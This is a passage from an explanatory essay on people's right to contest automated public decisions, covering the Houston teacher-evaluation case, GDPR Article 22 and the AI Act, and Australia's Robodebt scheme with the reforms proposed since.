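The couple could also show that a recorded value is wrong and that the correct one would reverse the result. To do so, they would need to see their data and try corrected values in the model, which Freiesleben and colleagues call "what-if" access. The city could hardly reject the new result without casting doubt on its own model.

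The remaining kind is "overruling evidence" about something the model ignores, such as proof that the visitors were relatives. Considering more evidence should not increase the expected number of wrong decisions if someone weighs it correctly. But the city has no model that accounts for whether visitors are relatives, so the couple must persuade an official, as in an ordinary hearing.

The proposal is designed to hold decision makers to their own aims, so it offers little to somebody who objects to those aims. The voucher applicant who moved to escape a violent partner can cite her reason for moving as relevant evidence if the agency deducts points for moves in order to predict who will keep a tenancy. But if the agency simply prefers people who have moved less, there is no prediction for her evidence to overrule. Freiesleben and colleagues also assume that the decision maker wants to correct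 its mistakes, and they leave open who should provide the evidence when it doesn't.

### Trade secrecy in Houston

In the Houston teachers' case, the school district did not have the evidence either. It had licensed its scoring system from the software company SAS, which kept the code secret from both the district and the teachers. The system compared the progress of each teacher's students with a state average. According to the US District Court for the Southern District of Texas' *Amended Summary Judgment Opinion* (2017), the district never checked the scores and conceded that teachers could not reproduce their own. Even the teachers' expert, who had much more access than any teacher would, could not reproduce them.

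Even a known mistake was hard to fix, because correcting one teacher's score would have required the district to pay for a new analysis of all teachers, which might have changed other scores. The judge concluded that teachers could not verify their own scores without the data behind all the others. Even a clear explanation of one teacher's result would not have been enough.

The district argued that the Constitution did not entitle teachers to put SAS out of business by exposing its trade secrets. The judge agreed, but said those secrets did not justify violating employees' rights. If a public agency bases high-stakes decisions on secret algorithms that people cannot check, the remedy is "to overturn the policy, while leaving the trade secrets intact". The agency that chose to buy a secret system therefore bears the consequences of that secrecy.

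The Melbourne researchers' accounts of this case need correcting. Lyons and colleagues wrote that twelve teachers won their due process claim, while the Pursuit article *What is the law when AI makes the 'decisions'?* (2021) gives the number as seven and the date as 2014. Seven teachers and the union filed the suit in 2014, but the 2017 opinion lists nine teachers. The twelve were union members who, according to the union's president, had lost their contracts over low scores. All twelve resigned, retired or moved to other posts without going through termination proceedings.

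The teachers' victory was also less complete than these accounts suggest. The district had asked the judge to rule in its favour without a trial, and the judge did so on every claim except the one that teachers could not meaningfully challenge their scores. The two sides settled in October 2017, so there was no final ruling that the district had violated anybody's rights. The teachers' national union, the AFT, reported in *Federal Suit Settlement* that the district had agreed not to dismiss teachers over scores they could not independently test or challenge. The district also paid $237,000 in legal costs (American School & University, *Houston district agrees not to use teacher evaluation method*, 2017).

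The judge wrote that teachers could not check the accuracy of their scores, meaning only that they could not check whether SAS had applied its own method correctly to the right data. The teachers also argued that the method was a bad measure of teaching, but they lost that argument because the Constitution allows governments to use "blunt tools". The ruling would therefore help a voucher applicant whose records are wrong, but not one who objects to the rule.

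### The right to contest in European law

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) contains an express right to contest some decisions. It appears in Article 22, part of the regulation's *Chapter III Rights of the data subject*, which has four paragraphs:

- **Paragraph 1** gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them.
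- **Paragraph 2** makes three exceptions: (a) the decision is necessary for a contract with the person; (b) EU or national law authorises it and lays down suitable safeguards; or (c) the person has explicitly consented.
- **Paragraph 3** requires the organisation to provide safeguards under exceptions (a) and (c). These must include at least the right to obtain human intervention, to express a point of view and to contest the decision.
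- **Paragraph 4** prohibits basing these decisions on sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity, except under narrow conditions.

Paragraph 3 leaves out exception (b), which public bodies often use. If a statute authorises a benefits agency to automate its decisions, Article 22(3) gives claimants no express right to contest them. The statute must contain "suitable measures" to protect people, but Article 22 does not specify them. Recital 71, in the regulation's preamble, recommends an explanation and a chance to challenge the decision in every case, but recitals are not binding. Claimants may still have a right of appeal under national law, but their rights depend on the country and the statute.

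Official guidance can obscure this difference. Ireland's Data Protection Commission, in *Your rights in relation to automated decision making, including profiling*, tells the public that safeguards under the three exceptions "may include" human intervention, although it is compulsory for contracts and consent. Emre Bayamlıoğlu, in *The right to contest automated decisions under the General Data Protection Regulation*, treats the right to contest as central to Article 22 and as including transparency requirements. If that is correct, Article 22 offers the weakest protection against the organisations that people are least able to avoid.

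Article 22 also covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing. If an Amsterdam official investigates an address before sending a warning, the city can argue that a person made the decision and that Article 22 does not apply. The EU's Court of Justice made that argument harder in its 2023 judgment on SCHUFA, a German credit-scoring agency. The court interpreted "decision" broadly, as Freiesleben and colleagues note, and held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score. By analogy, Article 22 might still apply when an official almost always follows a risk score, but the judgment concerned credit scoring and did not settle that question for public bodies.

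The Dun & Bradstreet Austria case began when a mobile phone company refused a customer a contract after an automated credit check. In its 2025 judgment, the court held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible account of how the system had actually used their personal data, and that a complex formula was not enough. A company that claims trade secrecy must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see. This lets someone outside the company examine the secret without making it public, a middle course that the Houston judge did not take.

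The court also suggested that it might be enough to tell people how different data would have changed the result. This is close to a counterfactual explanation, which Freiesleben and colleagues consider too weak to overturn a decision. They say the GDPR arguably entitles people to all three of their kinds of evidence, including information about disagreement between models. Their case is strongest for access to personal data and the chance to submit more evidence, because both fit the regulation's wording. A duty to train extra models and report how often they disagree would go well beyond anything the court has required.

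Article 86 of the EU's AI Act partly addresses the problem with "solely". When an organisation bases a significant decision on the output of certain high-risk AI systems, the person affected can ask for an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision, even if an official made the final choice. The Act's 2024 text set August 2, 2026 as the start date, though the right has little practical use until the Act's rules on which systems are high-risk also apply. Article 86 does not include a right to contest the decision. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 of the GDPR so that it would list when organisations may make solely automated decisions, instead of giving people a right not to be subject to them.

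### What a right to contest should contain

Kaminski and Urban (2021), in *The Right to Contest AI*, argue that the United States should adopt an individual right to contest AI decisions, modelled on due process. This right would supplement audits and other checks on whole systems, which most American proposals favoured. To show what it could contain, they compare existing schemes along two axes. The first is whether a scheme sets precise rules in advance or states a general standard to be interpreted later. The second is whether it concentrates on procedure or gives people substantive rights, which affect what the outcome should be.

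Article 22(3) is a general procedural standard that sets no deadline for a reply and no test for when the organisation must change its decision. Kaminski and Urban describe the right as "barely articulated". A more precise standard would specify what notice people receive, how long they have to object and how soon they must get an answer. The letter in the Amsterdam interviews met only part of that more precise standard. It gave people six weeks to object by telephone, but set no deadline for the city's response and included no evidence of illegal letting.

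Kaminski and Urban examine, among other schemes, the American process for disputing credit card charges. Cardholders who object in time can withhold the disputed amount while the card issuer investigates, and the issuer must either correct the bill or explain why it is right. A similar rule in Amsterdam would suspend any penalty until the city had produced its evidence. The couple would then need to know much less about the model, because the city would bear the burden of proving that they had let the flat.

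## Robodebt and the limits of individual appeals

Australia has a detailed procedure for contesting government decisions, and Lyons and colleagues proposed it as a model for contesting algorithmic ones in their 2019 workshop paper. Both kinds of decision tend to be made out of public view, and Australia had spent about 40 years refining its ways of challenging officials. Lyons informally identified the features that help or hinder people who want to object.

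The person first needs standing, which usually means the decision affected them. If an adverse decision is likely, good practice is for officials to warn the person and let them respond. After deciding, officials send a notice that explains how to seek a review. The person can then ask for a statement of reasons, which should contain the findings on the important facts, the evidence for them and the reasons for the decision.

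The agency usually conducts the first review itself, and an independent tribunal conducts the next. Both are merits reviews, in which the reviewer asks whether the decision was right and can replace it. In judicial review, a court considers only whether the decision was lawful, and normally sends an unlawful decision back to the agency to make again.

Lyons and colleagues attached design questions to each feature, such as whether a review by an algorithm would produce the same decision. They noted that an ombudsman or an audit may be better than individual appeals at finding systemic problems. They did not discuss Robodebt, a welfare debt scheme that the Australian government was then running under the same administrative law.

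### How averaging created debts

Robodebt is the popular name for a scheme that compared the income people reported to Centrelink, the welfare agency, with the income their employers reported to the tax office. *Automated decision-making*, an article by the law firm Hall & Wilcox, dates the scheme from 2016 to 2019. Benefits depended on what a person earned each fortnight, but the scheme used averages calculated from annual tax figures.

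An invented example shows how averaging income could create a false debt. A man earns $26,000 over 13 fortnights, then loses his job and spends the next 13 fortnights on benefits with no earnings. He reports all of this correctly and owes nothing. Averaging spreads the $26,000 over 26 fortnights, so he appears to have earned $1,000 in each, including the 13 when he had no job. Suppose the rules let him earn $150 a fortnight before his benefit falls, then reduce it by 50 cents for each extra dollar. The system calculates that Centrelink overpaid him by 0.5 × ($1,000 − $150) = $425 a fortnight, which adds up to a false debt of $5,525 over 13 fortnights.

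The tax office's figure and the arithmetic are both right, but an average is evidence of what he earned in a particular fortnight only if his income was steady. The Royal Commission that later investigated the scheme called the idea that averaging alone could prove a debt "unsound in the first place", in a passage reproduced by Self-Employed Australia, an advocacy group.

The government was supposed to prove that a person owed it money. Lyons and colleagues explain in their 2021 article that it instead used the letters to press people to prove they didn't. The man in the example would have needed payslips or bank records, possibly from years earlier, to show which fortnights he had worked. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* says that some people couldn't respond at all because of disadvantage, disability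 or distress. The government passed some debts to private collectors.

Robodebt did not use machine learning. It matched records and did simple arithmetic, so its calculations were not technically difficult to explain. One sentence in the letter could have told people that the government had averaged their annual income. Yet the notices did not explain how the system had calculated the debts, according to *Robodebt*, a policy page from the Australian Greens, a political party. People were therefore notified of debts without the reasons that the 2019 framework says should be available to them. By late 2016 the government was sending more than 20,000 notices a week, according to the legal magazine LSJ.

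### Why tribunal rulings did not stop the scheme

People could still appeal to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, and many won. The Department of Social Services' ministerial transcript *Questions on the Robodebt Royal Commission* says that in 2016 the tribunal began questioning the legal basis for averaging. On March 8, 2017, Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the tribunal, gave the first of five decisions explaining why the scheme was unlawful. The Royal Commission later counted at least 424 cases in which the tribunal had ruled against averaging.

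The scheme survived because the government neither appealed these rulings nor followed them. The tribunal did not publish its first-tier decisions on welfare. The government could have appealed to the second tier and got a public ruling if it thought Carney was wrong, or stopped averaging if it thought he was right. The Canberra Times quotes the Commission's finding that the Department of Human Services, which ran the scheme, "felt free to reject the reasoning in those decisions". By not appealing, it also protected the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for the policy, from bad publicity.

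Losing in this way cost the government very little. According to the Greens' page, which cites the Commission, the government asserted debts against 453,000 people under the scheme, so the 424 cases amount to fewer than one per thousand people. An agency that cancels debts only for people who win appeals loses almost none of the money.

Officials may also have failed to notice how often the tribunal reached the same conclusion. The New Daily (2023) reported that the manager of the department's appeals branch told the Commission she had not read a key ruling, or the 2014 legal advice that averaging would be unlawful. She said that a branch of 400 people could not read all 13,000 decisions the tribunal made each year. That is about 33 decisions per person, so reading them all was feasible. But somebody would also have had to recognise that hundreds of individual losses had the same cause.

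### Amato, the class action and the refunds

Lyons and colleagues write that the government conceded the system was unlawful, and agreed to refunds, only after the launch of a class action. The order of events is right, but they leave out Deanna Amato's case, in which the government made the concession. Amato, represented by Victoria Legal Aid, challenged her debt in the Federal Court in 2019. She had first learned of the debt when the government kept her tax refund. On November 27, 2019, the government consented to orders declaring that the debt was not valid, because averaged income was not enough to establish it. About a week earlier, the government had announced that it would stop raising debts on averaging alone. Lawyers filed the class action that month.

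Amato's case therefore achieved what hundreds of tribunal wins had not. Under the 2019 framework, judicial review looks like the weaker remedy for an individual, because a court usually can't make a new decision. But in Robodebt it did more for everyone else, because the court publicly declared a legal flaw that their debts shared with Amato's.

But an agency can prevent such a ruling. Before Amato, Madeleine Masterton also went to the Federal Court with Victoria Legal Aid's help, and the government recalculated her debt to zero. That gave her what she needed and left the court with no debt to rule on.

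Counts of the people affected vary, partly because not everybody paid. The government claimed $1.7 billion in debts against 453,000 people, and The New Daily reports that it wrongly recovered more than $750 million from 381,000. In May 2020 the government announced refunds of about $721 million. It settled the class action that November for $1.2 billion, according to The New Daily (2023), but most of this sum was the refunds and debts the government agreed not to collect. Only $112 million was compensation, less than $300 for each person who had paid.

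The Royal Commission then revealed how much officials had known, and members of the class action sought more compensation. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay a further $475 million, subject to the court's approval. Even before that, the Commission had put the scheme's net cost to the government at $565 million, although its designers had suggested it would save $1.5 billion.

### The last line of defence

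The 2021 article uses Robodebt as its main example in concluding that contestation should be "the last line of defence". Lyons and colleagues argue that appeals place the greatest burden on people who may have the least time, money and knowledge, while the system that caused the error stays in place. They also cite the AI Now Institute's finding that governments have used their appeals processes to justify resisting oversight and reform. Like Almada, they would rather prevent harm through lawful design and consultation, backed by monitoring and audits.

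Robodebt clearly supports the claim that appeals are not enough, but it also raises doubts about oversight. Community Legal Centres Australia notes that the scheme continued even though several regulatory and oversight agencies held inquiries while it was running. An agency can ignore an auditor as easily as it ignored Carney unless somebody can make it respond.

A good audit would still have measured the error rate across all the debts, which the tribunal could not do. People who appeal are not a random sample, so the share who win does not show how many of the other debts are false. An auditor could have drawn a few hundred debts at random, obtained the payslips and checked each debt, including those of people who never opened the letter. A class action can win refunds for people who did not appeal, and it spreads the legal costs. But it usually comes after the harm, and in this case the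 last offer of compensation came about six years after the scheme ended.

Neither includes a duty to act on repeated losses. A rule could require the agency to either appeal for a public ruling or suspend a method after a tribunal has rejected it a few times. Under such a rule, Carney's decisions would have required the agency to make that choice in 2017.

The trigger should be repeated reversals for the same reason, since an agency may lose many appeals through no fault of its own when people bring new evidence that it could not have had. The count would also need to include cases that the agency conceded before a ruling. Otherwise it could stay below the threshold by conceding cases, as it did with Masterton.

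### What individual review can still do

None of these collective remedies can establish whether the man in the example worked in March or in September, because that requires someone willing to check his payslips. Individual review can also help him sooner. A successful tribunal appeal in 2017 could cancel his debt that year, whereas a person who relied on the class action had to wait until at least 2020 for a refund. The fixed sum in a collective settlement is also hard to divide fairly, because some people lost a few hundred dollars and others suffered severe distress.

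Individual cases also supply the evidence that other forms of accountability depend on. Carney could rule on averaging only because somebody had appealed, and the 424 cases later allowed the Commission to show that the government had had ample warning. Lyons and colleagues add that appeals matter regardless of their results, because contesting a decision can be a way of exercising autonomy, and so a right as well as a form of protection.

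These are good reasons to keep individual review, but it is getting harder to run. Boughey (2026), in *Administrative Justice in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, says that large language models have drastically increased the workload of many tribunals and complaints bodies. The Administrative Review Tribunal, which replaced the Administrative Appeals Tribunal in 2024, can now decide more cases without an oral hearing, under a change Parliament passed in February 2026 (Hall & Wilcox, *No hearing?*, 2026). If more appeals arrive and fewer people get a hearing, there is a stronger argument for finding common errors before they reach a tribunal.

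### Reform since the Royal Commission

The Royal Commission delivered its report in July 2023. The Robodebt Royal Commission's *Report* (2023) page lists 57 recommendations. Several aim to stop officials from ignoring relevant tribunal decisions, according to The Canberra Times, and two concern automation. Recommendation 17.1, quoted in IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk*, is that the government "should consider legislative reform" to create a consistent legal framework, with a clear path to review and public information about where agencies use automation. Recommendation 17.2 concerns a new or existing body that would monitor and audit automated decisions, including for fairness and bias.

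The Australian Government accepted 56 recommendations in full or in principle, but accepting advice to "consider" a law did not commit it to passing one. iTnews' *Gov considers automated decision-making laws* reported at the time that the government had also promised only to consider an oversight body. The Attorney-General's Department's *Automated Decision-Making Reform* (2025) describes a public consultation that ended in January 2025. In July 2026, the government again said it would develop a framework, according to Pollock's *Govt to develop framework regulating the use of ADM within federal agencies* (2026).

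Some narrower rules have been introduced in the meantime. The Office of Parliamentary Counsel, which drafts federal legislation, states in its *Instructor Guidance Note—Automated decision making* (2026) that a system needs express legal authority to make an administrative decision. From December 10, 2026, organisations under the main privacy principles must include information about automated decisions in their privacy policies, according to the Attorney-General's Department. The information regulator reviewed the websites of 23 agencies with legal authority to automate decisions, and only four explicitly disclosed that they did so, according to Kate Chaney MP's *Push for path to appeal computer-determined health care* (2026).

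Chaney, an independent member of Parliament, introduced a more complete proposal on September 7, 2026. The bill develops ideas from her policy paper, *Fairer and Faster Government Decisions* (Chaney, 2026), which points out that the government's existing mandatory policy applies only to AI. That policy would not have covered Robodebt, so the new framework also includes simple calculations. According to a machine-written summary in OPAX's *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026), the bill would also require risk assessments, create a public register of systems and let the Commonwealth Ombudsman audit them. The government is unlikely to support the bill while developing its own framework.

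| Proposal | Notice | Reasons | Review | Redress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Royal Commission's recommendation 17.1 | General, on departmental websites | General, on how the process works | A "clear path" to review | Not specified |
| Government's planned framework | Not settled | Not settled | Not settled | Not settled |
| Chaney's bill and policy paper | To each person affected | Meaningful explanation of the decision; technical detail on request | Quick internal review, then external merits review, for high-risk uses | A new decision; no compensation scheme |

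Chaney's proposal comes closest to the 2019 framework. Under it, people would have learned that Robodebt relied on averaging, and an Ombudsman's audit might have exposed the false debts of people who did not appeal. The policy paper says that nobody identified or corrected the scheme's illegality because there was no proper independent oversight, but this is only half right, since Carney identified it in 2017. The paper would require agencies to act on problems that people report, which helps, but it doesn't specifically require them to appeal or stop after repeated tribunal losses.

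Its most useful addition may be the power to override a result. Chaney's paper describes an automated tool that calculates support packages for older Australians, and similar plans for the National Disability Insurance Scheme, which funds support for disabled people. A reviewer who thought the aged-care result was wrong could reassess the person and enter the answers again, but could not change the tool's output. Under the disability plans, even the tribunal could only order a reassessment. Lyons and colleagues asked in 2019 whether an algorithmic review would just repeat the original decision, and the same can happen here even though a person conducts the review.

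After complaints, an Ombudsman's investigation and pressure from the Senate, the government allowed humans to override the aged-care tool. But according to Kate Chaney MP's *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026* (2026), they can do so only when a result is "clearly incorrect". That could exclude borderline cases in which a reviewer would have made a different judgement. In June 2026, the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2026) warned that a disability bill would extend automation while cutting back many of the protections that apply to human decisions.

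The government is also restarting penalties under the Targeted Compliance Framework, which can suspend or cancel the benefits of job seekers who don't meet their obligations. It began pausing some of the most severe penalties more than two years earlier because of IT errors and failures to implement social security policy. Brookes (2026), in *‘Flawed and dangerous’ welfare compliance reboot*, reported on October 20, 2026 that these penalties would resume the following week. The employment department cited "necessary IT changes" and "improved guidance and training", while advocates objected that the government had not shown how it dealt with unfair and unlawful decisions. Better software and training may prevent some mistakes, but they don't give job seekers any new right to notice, reasons, review or redress. Under Chaney's policy paper, cancelling a benefit could count as a high-risk use,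 and a person would have to check the decision and be able to change it.
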